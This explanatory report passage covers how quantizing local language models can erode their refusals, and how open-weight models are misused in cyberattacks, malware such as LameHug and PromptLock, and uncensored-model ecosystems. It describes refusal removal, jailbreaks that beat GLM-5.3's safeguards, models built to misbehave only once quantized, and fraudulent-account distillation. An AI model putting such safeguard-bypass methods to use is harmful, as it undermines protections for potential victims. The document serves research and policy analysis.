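| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Half the real errors | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double the real errors | +10.7 | −17.8 |
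| Reversed errors | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled and random errors, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |

Shuffled and random errors of the same size hardly changed the models' refusals on average, so the size of the disturbance alone does not explain the shift. Reversing the real rounding errors appeared to reverse the shift, and larger errors produced a larger one. Kaya concluded that the direction of the shift came from the particular pattern of rounding errors.

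Individually, the six artificial errors changed Llama-3.2-3B's compliance by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, and one came within about three points of the real copy, so real rounding errors are not necessarily special. Rounding seems to be more like a single draw from a wide range of outcomes. The result is fixed once someone has made the file, so everyone who downloads it gets the same one.

Six draws are too few to describe the range well, and neither reversed model differed significantly from its original. In Llama-3.2-3B, the three shuffled errors alone lowered compliance by nearly 5 points on average. Kaya estimates that up to a third of that model's shift may not depend on the sign of the errors, in which case the first explanation could account for part of the shift.

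A routine perplexity check would probably miss the change in behavior of the model with half the real errors. Its perplexity on the original model's own harmless replies was only about 0.5% higher, but its rate of complying with requests was already 5.8 percentage points lower.

Looking inside the model also failed to show reliably whether it would still refuse. Earlier research had found a pattern in a model's internal numbers that goes with refusing. Kaya found that the real rounding errors shifted this pattern in the expected direction, but so did errors that left behaviour unchanged. Kadadekar measured the same pattern and could not use it to tell the damaged builds from the others.

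### Damage from further training, and its repair

Some quantization methods train the model a little further so that it adapts to the rounding, and this training can weaken refusals more than the rounding does. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three such methods, along with AWQ, on Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B Instruct. The original Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 0.3% of harmful requests. After 4-bit quantization with further training on harmless examples, it gave harmful answers to 17 to 42%, depending on the method. When the examples included harmful or manipulative material, the figure rose to 71 to 85%.

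With the same methods and harmless examples, 8-bit copies gave harmful answers to 15 to 42% of requests. Going from 8 bits to 4 therefore added less than two percentage points, and most of the damage probably came from the training. Precision mattered more below 4 bits, with a range of 37 to 82% at 2 bits.

AWQ does no further training, and its results are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues compare a harmful-answer rate of 42.4% for Llama 2 quantized to 4 bits with 0.3% for the original, but they measured the 42.4% using token-sampling settings meant to weaken refusals. With those settings, the original gave harmful answers 25.1% of the time, so quantization added 17 percentage points at 4 bits and 14 at 8 bits. The 8-bit increase is still large, given that Kadadekar and Kaya found practically none at 8 bits. Kaya's models always picked the most likely token, so the random sampling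 in Chen and colleagues' tests may have exposed refusals that were already close to failing.

Chen and colleagues mainly propose a way to repair the quantized copy's safety. They had the original and the copy answer the same prompts, then trained the copy to prefer the original's answers, changing only the weights that seemed most important for safety. After 1.2 hours of GPU time, the 4-bit Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 1.8% of requests and had lost little quality. The repaired 2-bit version still gave harmful answers to 12.4%.

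Reaching the 1.8% rate meant changing the most important 60% of all the weights. Changing only 20% gave a rate of 13.9%. For AWQ, Chen and colleagues instead kept the important weights at 16 bits, which brought the copy back to about the original's level. If they again chose 60% of the weights, the file would average more than 11 bits per weight and lose most of the benefit of quantization.

The repair shows that a 4-bit model can refuse nearly as well as its original. But whoever makes the copy must first notice the loss, and then needs the original model and a suitable GPU to correct it.

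### Rounding the conversation instead of the weights

A program can save more memory by also quantizing the cache of keys and values, the model's working memory of the conversation. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) left the weights of eleven chat models at 16 bits and quantized only the cache. They counted how many requests the models had refused before quantization but complied with after it.

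The results varied widely between models. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals, Mistral 7B lost 15.2% and Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.8%. Gemma 2 9B kept nearly all of its refusals at 3 bits but lost 91.8% at 2 bits. A perplexity check would have missed Mistral's loss, because its perplexity was only 3% higher with the 4-bit cache. The check would have detected a problem with Qwen2.5-7B, whose perplexity was already 1,803 times as high with a 6-bit cache.

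The measure counts refusals that the model lost but not any that it gained, so some of the 15.2% could be the kind of two-way change that Kaya saw in 8-bit copies. That share is probably small, because Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.2% of its refusals with a simulated 8-bit cache.

Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to shared scales. A few positions in the keys and values hold much larger numbers than the rest and set the step size for all of them, just as one large weight does in a block of a GGUF file. If the model's refusals depend on small differences at the other positions, rounding erases them. Using a separate scale for every 64 numbers helps in that case, and it cut Mistral's loss from 15.2% to 7.3%. It did almost nothing for Qwen2.5-7B, but keeping the cache of that model's first two layers at 16 bits cut the loss from 90.3% to 1.9% and used 7% more memory.

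Storing the cache in 8 bits did not always preserve refusals. In vLLM, a program that many providers use to serve models, Qwen2.5-7B lost 30.3% of its refusals when the cache used one standard 8-bit format. Hosted models can therefore lose refusals in the same way, although their providers can still filter the answers. A local model's file does not by itself determine what the model refuses, because two people with identical weights can get different refusals if one compresses the cache.

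### Why the studies disagree

The sharpest disagreement is over Llama 3.2 3B. Kadadekar found that the model refused harmful requests less often when quantized, by 23 percentage points with AWQ and 21 with GPTQ. Kaya found no significant change with AWQ, and with GPTQ the model's compliance rate fell by 5 percentage points.

The two studies used different programs to make the files, so the rounding errors differed. Kaya says that alone could change the result. The studies also used different requests, and Kaya's two settings show that quantization can affect refusals of blunt requests differently from refusals of disguised ones. Neither study separates the effect of how the file was made from the effect of which requests were used.

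The number of bits explains only part of the pattern. Very low precision is risky, and three of Kadadekar's six Q2_K builds failed. But Q3_K_S did much less damage than AWQ and GPTQ despite using fewer bits. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 134 v3*, which seems to belong to the same project, puts Q3_K_S at 3.5 bits per weight and the other two at about 4.0. Kaya's Q4_K_M files and one of the mlx-lm formats both took 5.0 bits per weight, but only the mlx-lm format made Qwen2.5-3B more compliant.

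It is unclear why Q4_K_M did so well in both studies. Q4_K_M gives extra bits to the most sensitive matrices, but an mlx-lm recipe with a similar mixture of 4 and 6 bits still shifted Qwen2.5-3B by 8 points. AWQ and GPTQ may do worse because they are designed to preserve a model's output on sample text, which ordinarily contains few refusals. If so, GGUF files made with an importance matrix could have the same weakness. Kaya tested Q4_K_M only without an importance matrix.

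An earlier audit of 66 quantized variants, which Kaya cites, also found that no method was consistently the safest. Kadadekar, Kaya, and Chen and colleagues tested nothing larger than the 7-billion-parameter class, so there is little evidence about larger models that people ran at home in 2026, such as Qwen3.6 27B. Someone can also exploit quantization by building a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once quantized.

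For a user with enough memory, Q8_0 or Q6_K is the cautious choice, and Q4_K_M is the best supported of the 4-bit formats. Anyone who publishes a quantized model would have to test the original and the finished file on the same harmful requests to know whether the quantized version still refuses them. A developer can instead release the model at 4 bits, as Moonshot AI did with most of Kimi K2.6's weights, and can then test the same weights that people will run.

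### GPT4All had few refusals to lose

These studies don't show how quantization affected refusals in the first GPT4All model. Its 4-bit file used Q4_0, which neither Kadadekar nor Kaya tested. More importantly, most of the models they studied had learned to refuse in training, while Nomic had removed refusals from GPT4All's training data and never published a refusal rate. If the 16-bit version refused only 5% of harmful requests, for example, quantization could have lowered that rate by at most 5 percentage points.

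GPT4All's refusal rate was not necessarily zero. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, base models with no training as assistants still refused 10 to 31% of harmful medical requests, compared with 37 to 75% for models with that training. But those models were much newer than LLaMA, and rounding the weights could have raised GPT4All's rate as easily as lowered it. Nomic published both the 4-bit file and the small trained addition used to make it, so anyone who also has the LLaMA weights could still compare refusal rates before and after rounding.

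## Misuse of local models and the safeguards that remain, 2025 and 2026

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organizations on protecting their computers, reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. Attackers were using programs that let a language model work through an intrusion step by step. The agency said this had become so cheap because the programs were widely available and attackers combined them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). These resellers sell access to hosted models, typically through stolen or fraudulent accounts.

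NCSC staff published the warning as a blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). Martin's account of it does not specify where the open models ran. A hosting service or server company could have intervened if the models ran on its machines, but nobody could have done so if they ran on the attackers' own computers.

### Skill at hacking and the size of the model

Open-weight models have become good enough at hacking to be worth using for it. In October 2026, Barry estimated for Epoch AI that the best of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released during most of 2025.

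One of its tests was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The network had no defenders watching it, so a real company would have been harder to attack.

These models are too large for a laptop. GLM-5.2 would take about 455 GB at 4.84 bits per weight. AISI also allowed each attempt 100 million tokens, which a home computer would need 58 days to generate at 20 tokens per second. Much of that total is probably text the model reads, which is faster than writing it, but an attacker in a hurry would still do better to rent a server or pay a hosting service. At the developer's advertised prices, a full attempt with GLM-5.2 would have cost about $46.

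The most capable attacks using open models probably ran on somebody else's hardware. A small model on a laptop is enough for simpler jobs, such as drafting deceptive letters, which also leave the least evidence of which model was used.

### Two malicious programs that called a model

Investigators can sometimes tell where a model ran by analyzing the malware that used it. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described LameHug, a malicious program that attackers had emailed to Ukrainian officials. LameHug generated its commands with Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter model that it reached through Hugging Face's online service. The response team linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. Because the model was hosted online rather than run locally, Hugging Face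 could have cut off the program's access.

In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware (software that locks files for ransom), which it named PromptLock. The malware used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b through Ollama. Researchers at New York University then identified it as a prototype they had built for a study. PromptLock had no known victims.

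PromptLock's model, gpt-oss-20b, takes more than 12 GB, which would be a conspicuous download on a victim's computer. ESET pointed out that the program could instead contact a remote server running Ollama. A criminal who copied the design could own that server, rent it or use one that a stranger had left open to the internet.

| Case | Model | Where the model ran | Real attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
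| LameHug, July 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Hosting service | Yes |
| PromptLock, August 2025 | gpt-oss-20b | A server running Ollama | No, university prototype |
| Attacks reported by the NCSC, autumn 2026 | Various open models | Not stated | Yes |
| Attacks reported by the NCSC, autumn 2026 | Hosted models through illegal resellers | Provider's computers | Yes |

None of these cases is a confirmed attack with a model on the attacker's own computer, partly because such attacks are hard to confirm. Investigators traced LameHug's model because the program had to contact a service over the internet. A criminal who writes a letter with a local model and pastes it into an email leaves no such connection.

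### Counting unfiltered models

Published models are much easier to count than their uses. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes a search of Hugging Face for models whose refusals someone had deliberately removed or weakened. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, people published 3,471 such models there, and others repackaged them into 8,164 compressed versions, mostly for use on ordinary computers. Models with 3 to 8 billion weights, which suit laptops, made up 41% of the entries.

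Producers published about 89 new unfiltered models a month until November 2025, when a program appeared that automated the removal of refusals, which until then had required some understanding of how a model works. Over the next four and a half months, they published an average of about 338 a month.

An earlier count, made on a different basis, gives a similar total. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) classified 11,598 models on Hugging Face as unfiltered. They started from a small set of models and data sets that they had labelled by hand, then followed the links between models, such as when one was a further-trained or compressed version of another. They checked a random sample of 84 of the models they had classified as unfiltered, and all 84 met their definition, so few of the rest are likely to be misclassified.

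But their definition includes models that never had any refusals to remove. The most popular model on their list, with over 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model that developers worldwide have built on. LLaMA would have qualified too. Download figures are also a poor measure of use, since automated systems download the same file repeatedly and a person can download a file once and use it for years.

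A model labeled "unfiltered" may not answer every request either. 10a Labs cites another survey in which such models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

### From models to applications

Both groups of researchers also looked for software that uses these models. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended an unfiltered model. More than a third were general chatbots, and 16% were security tools. It classified 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that depends on having no safeguards. Nine were dedicated malware generators.

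That 25% describes what programmers published, not how people used it. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark) in total, or seven each on average, and many may have had no users besides their authors. GPT-5, a language model, sorted the applications, and nobody compared its labels with a human's. It could easily have mislabeled security tools, because legitimate testers and criminals describe their software in much the same words.

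Lin and colleagues found clearer signs of harm in services that ran on unfiltered models. They identified 52 websites offering things like sexual role-play, hacking assistance and malicious code. Some of the role-play involved children. One site reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. They also found 32 listings about unfiltered models on three underground forums, including some in which experienced users taught newcomers to set up their own.

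The websites use open-weight models but are hosted services, so police can look for their operators, servers and payments. Only the people who followed the forum lessons on their own machines were running models locally, and the researchers could not count them.

### Servers left open and use that nobody sees

Some local models are not private, because other people can reach them over the internet. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but a user can change a setting to let other machines reach it and may forget to restrict which ones. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 Ollama servers in 130 countries that were reachable from the open internet at some point during 293 days of scanning. Anyone who finds such a server may be able to use its model at the owner's expense.

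An attacker can benefit from running a model on a stranger's server because an investigation would lead to the owner first, although the owner might have logs. The survey counted reachable machines whether or not criminals had used them, and it counted a server that appeared for one afternoon the same as one that stayed open all year. It also missed every computer whose owner had kept the default setting, which presumably includes nearly all laptops.

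Any estimate of total misuse depends on the share of cases that comes to light, which nobody has measured for local models. Ten discovered frauds written with local models would mean about twenty in total if investigators usually discover half of them, but ten thousand if they discover one in a thousand. The share surely differs between crimes, because an intrusion leaves records on the victim's network, while a fraudulent letter looks much the same no matter who or what wrote it.

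The cases that become public are also a biased sample. Most involve a hosting service, an exposed server or a published program, because researchers can find those. The shortage of confirmed cases on personal computers is therefore weak evidence that such cases are rare.

### Watching for bulk collection of answers

GPT4All began with about a million answers that Nomic AI bought from OpenAI in a week. A provider that noticed such a collection could stop it and so prevent the student model from being trained. By 2026, providers were looking for such collections. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic said it caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still active, before MiniMax had released the model it was training.

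Detection is difficult, probably because the accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which an ordinary enthusiastic customer could easily reach. A provider therefore has to use similar prompts, shared payment details or coordinated timing to recognize that thousands of accounts belong together.

Even a provider that does this well can only close the accounts. Whoever ran them keeps the answers already collected, and a small number may be enough. The Stanford researchers trained a strong reasoning model on 1,000 worked solutions, and a provider is unlikely to notice so few requests. A developer can also avoid the problem by choosing an open-weight teacher such as DeepSeek-R1, whose licence allows distillation.

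### What a developer can do before release

A developer has the most control just before publishing the weights. Refusal training, the usual safeguard, leaves dangerous knowledge in the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep that knowledge out by filtering documents relevant to biological threats from the training text. They trained several models this way, each with 6.9 billion weights, about the size of the first GPT4All.

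They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about such threats. The filtered models resisted this far better than models protected only by later safety training, and performed as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks. An attacker would need suitable text and a lot of computing power to undo this safeguard, but needs neither to remove refusals.

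O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use the dangerous information missing from their training when the prompt included it, and programs for running local models now often have web search, which could supply it. Filtering also suits some subjects better than others. A model can be a good assistant without knowing much about pathogens, but it would be a poor programmer if it knew nothing about software flaws. Developers also have to decide on the filter before the most expensive part of training, so filtering cannot change the models people already have.

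Developers can also test how dangerous an attacker could make their model. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained versions of the larger one to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. These versions did worse than o3, which OpenAI offered only as a hosted service, and in biology they gained little over existing open-weight models. OpenAI considered these results when deciding to publish. Such a test is much closer than a count of refusals to the marginal-risk test that Kapoor and colleagues had asked for. But OpenAI could only try the methods it knew in 2025, and an attacker in 2027 can use better ones on the same weights.

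The third option is to delay releasing the weights. Z.ai did this for a time after announcing GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and gave safety as the reason. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, called this the first such public justification by a Chinese lab "to the best of my knowledge", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Z.ai said it had added systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training can be part of the weights. The screening and monitoring run on Z.ai's own service, so anyone who runs the model elsewhere can leave them out.

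The training seems to have been weak as well. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude. They published this for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had an interest in the result. But the nonprofit SaferAI found much the same with the previous version, GLM-5.2, which refused none of its tasks in offensive hacking and sensitive biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. AISI also reported that safeguards had hardly hindered its tests of open-weight models.

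### Removing files from hosting sites

Most people get local models from a few websites, which can delete files. Hugging Face, the largest, acts against unfiltered models only when users report them, according to Lin and colleagues. A third of the unfiltered models they found there were also on at least one of five other sites.

10a Labs argues that deleting an unfiltered model from Hugging Face does little because compressed copies, which can run on a laptop, remain. Each unfiltered model has 2.4 such copies on average, usually under other people's accounts. Other people had made about 1,800 copies of a single producer's 192 models.

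In the same data, three accounts made 52% of the copies, which gives some hope for enforcement. One of the three disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers had collected their data, along with its 936 compressed models, or 11% of the total. The researchers don't say who removed it. They write that its models survive in other copies, which is plausible, but they don't say how many.

Deleting the busiest accounts would probably cause a temporary shortage. Compressing a model takes one command and no special skill, so others could soon take over. One of the three accounts is also a general conversion service, and only 6% of its more than 26,000 models are unfiltered. Closing it would inconvenience many people who had done nothing wrong.

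Convenience does seem to matter, though. The number of new applications using unfiltered models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025, and most of that growth came before the jump in the number of models. The researchers connect the growth with the convenience of Ollama's library. Of the applications they found, 43% mentioned Ollama in their instructions, 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face, and 30% used one family of unfiltered models available in Ollama's library. If Ollama removed such models, people who use whatever is easiest might choose another model, but anyone who wanted an unfiltered one could still download it elsewhere.

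### Traces on a seized computer

The programs that run local models may keep records of what people typed. For *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026), Murtuza installed LM Studio, Ollama and llama.cpp on clean copies of Windows and Linux, entered the same ten prompts in each, shut the machines down and searched their disks to see what an investigator could recover.

| Program and way of using it | Prompts recovered from the disk | Replies recovered |
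|---|---|---|
| LM Studio, chat window | All | All |
| Ollama, typed at the command line | All | None |
| Ollama, requests from another program | None in the prompt history | None |
| llama.cpp, prompt included in the starting command | All | None |
| llama.cpp, interactive conversation | None | None |

(The test measured replies directly only for LM Studio. For the other programs, "none" means that the files Murtuza searched for prompts do not record them.)

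LM Studio stores each conversation in a readable file with the time, the model's name and its settings. It may also keep copies of attached documents after the user deletes the conversation. An investigator could learn more from these files than from many suspects' email. With llama.cpp, the conversation may exist only in the computer's RAM, which an investigator would have to copy while the machine is still on.

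A model file is hard to overlook because it takes up gigabytes, whichever program runs it. Its GGUF metadata can help an investigator work out whether the model could have written a particular text. Owning the file is not evidence of a crime, since millions of people have one.

Murtuza assumed that the investigator had legal authority and full access to the machine, and that the suspect had not encrypted the disk or tried to destroy evidence. The assumption about encryption is generous, because many new laptops encrypt their disks automatically, and investigators then need the password or another way to unlock them. The programs were versions from August 2025, and later versions may store different data.

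The larger limit is that police need a suspect before they can seize a computer. Traces can help convict someone, but they can't reveal a crime that nobody has connected to that person, and police find them too late to prevent it. The traces can also be intimate, because people tell chatbots things they wouldn't write anywhere else. Journalists and patients leave these records just as fraudsters do, so Murtuza wants search warrants to specify exactly what investigators may look for.

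### Fixing what attackers would exploit

The remaining safeguard, good cyber security practice, works the same way wherever the attacker's model runs. Martin reports that the NCSC said nearly everything it had seen in the attacks of autumn 2026 "can be prevented by implementing cyber security best practice". The attackers used familiar weaknesses, such as a forgotten access key, but found them faster. Their programs tried so many things that defenders could easily notice them, although the agency warned that later versions might be harder to notice.

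Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses, and they get a head start because open models lag behind closed ones. In early 2026, Anthropic developed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated attacks by itself, and at first gave access only to selected defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. About five months after Anthropic announced the model, GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to anyone.

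Critics had long doubted that restricting such models could do more than give defenders time to prepare. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had already closed much of the gap and that organizations had to get ready for attacks. Defenders seem to have used the time. In November, the head of the NCSC said that Linux kernel developers alone had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

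However, a fix protects only those who have installed it, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test for Epoch AI in which GLM-5.3 studied Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model produced working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Faster updates would shorten this period, but many hospitals, factories and small firms take weeks or months to install them.

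David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now, because defenders can't yet rely on it to act by itself. Martin (2026) reported this on 22 September in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, adding that attacks had not risen to match the record number of fixes. Two months later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks. The change may be less abrupt than it looks, because the earlier statement compared attacks with the large number of newly discovered flaws, while the later attacks used old ones.

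Hardening computers only helps against harms that involve breaking into them. It doesn't protect an elderly man from a convincing scam letter, or a woman from faked sexual images of herself. The defences against those harms are still banks that question unusual payments, websites that take images down, and the police.

### What the law requires of developers who publish weights

The main laws regulate developers, and they decide which models to cover largely by how much computing went into training.

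California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy such a model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law has no exemption for open weights. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying", which covers a download. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, but a developer that has published its weights may never hear of one. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the Californian law closely and also makes no general exception for open weights.

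The European Union's AI Act normally requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Developers who release the weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt, though they must still respect copyright and summarize their training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of those models must test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

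These thresholds exclude most models that fit on a personal computer. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text. A model with 27 billion weights would therefore reach the European threshold after about 62 trillion tokens and the Californian one after about 620 trillion. Qwen2.5 was trained on up to 18 trillion tokens. The European Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk if it is capable enough, but California has no comparable power under SB 53.

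Even much larger open models may fall below California's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. GLM-5.1 uses about 40 billion weights per token, so it would have needed over 400 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold. A law based on training operations can miss a model that is good at hacking, especially if its developer trained it efficiently or by distillation.

The volunteers who alter or compress a published model are mostly outside these laws too. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals or converting it to 4 bits uses a tiny fraction of that. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the White House's voluntary framework for advanced AI did not cover open models.
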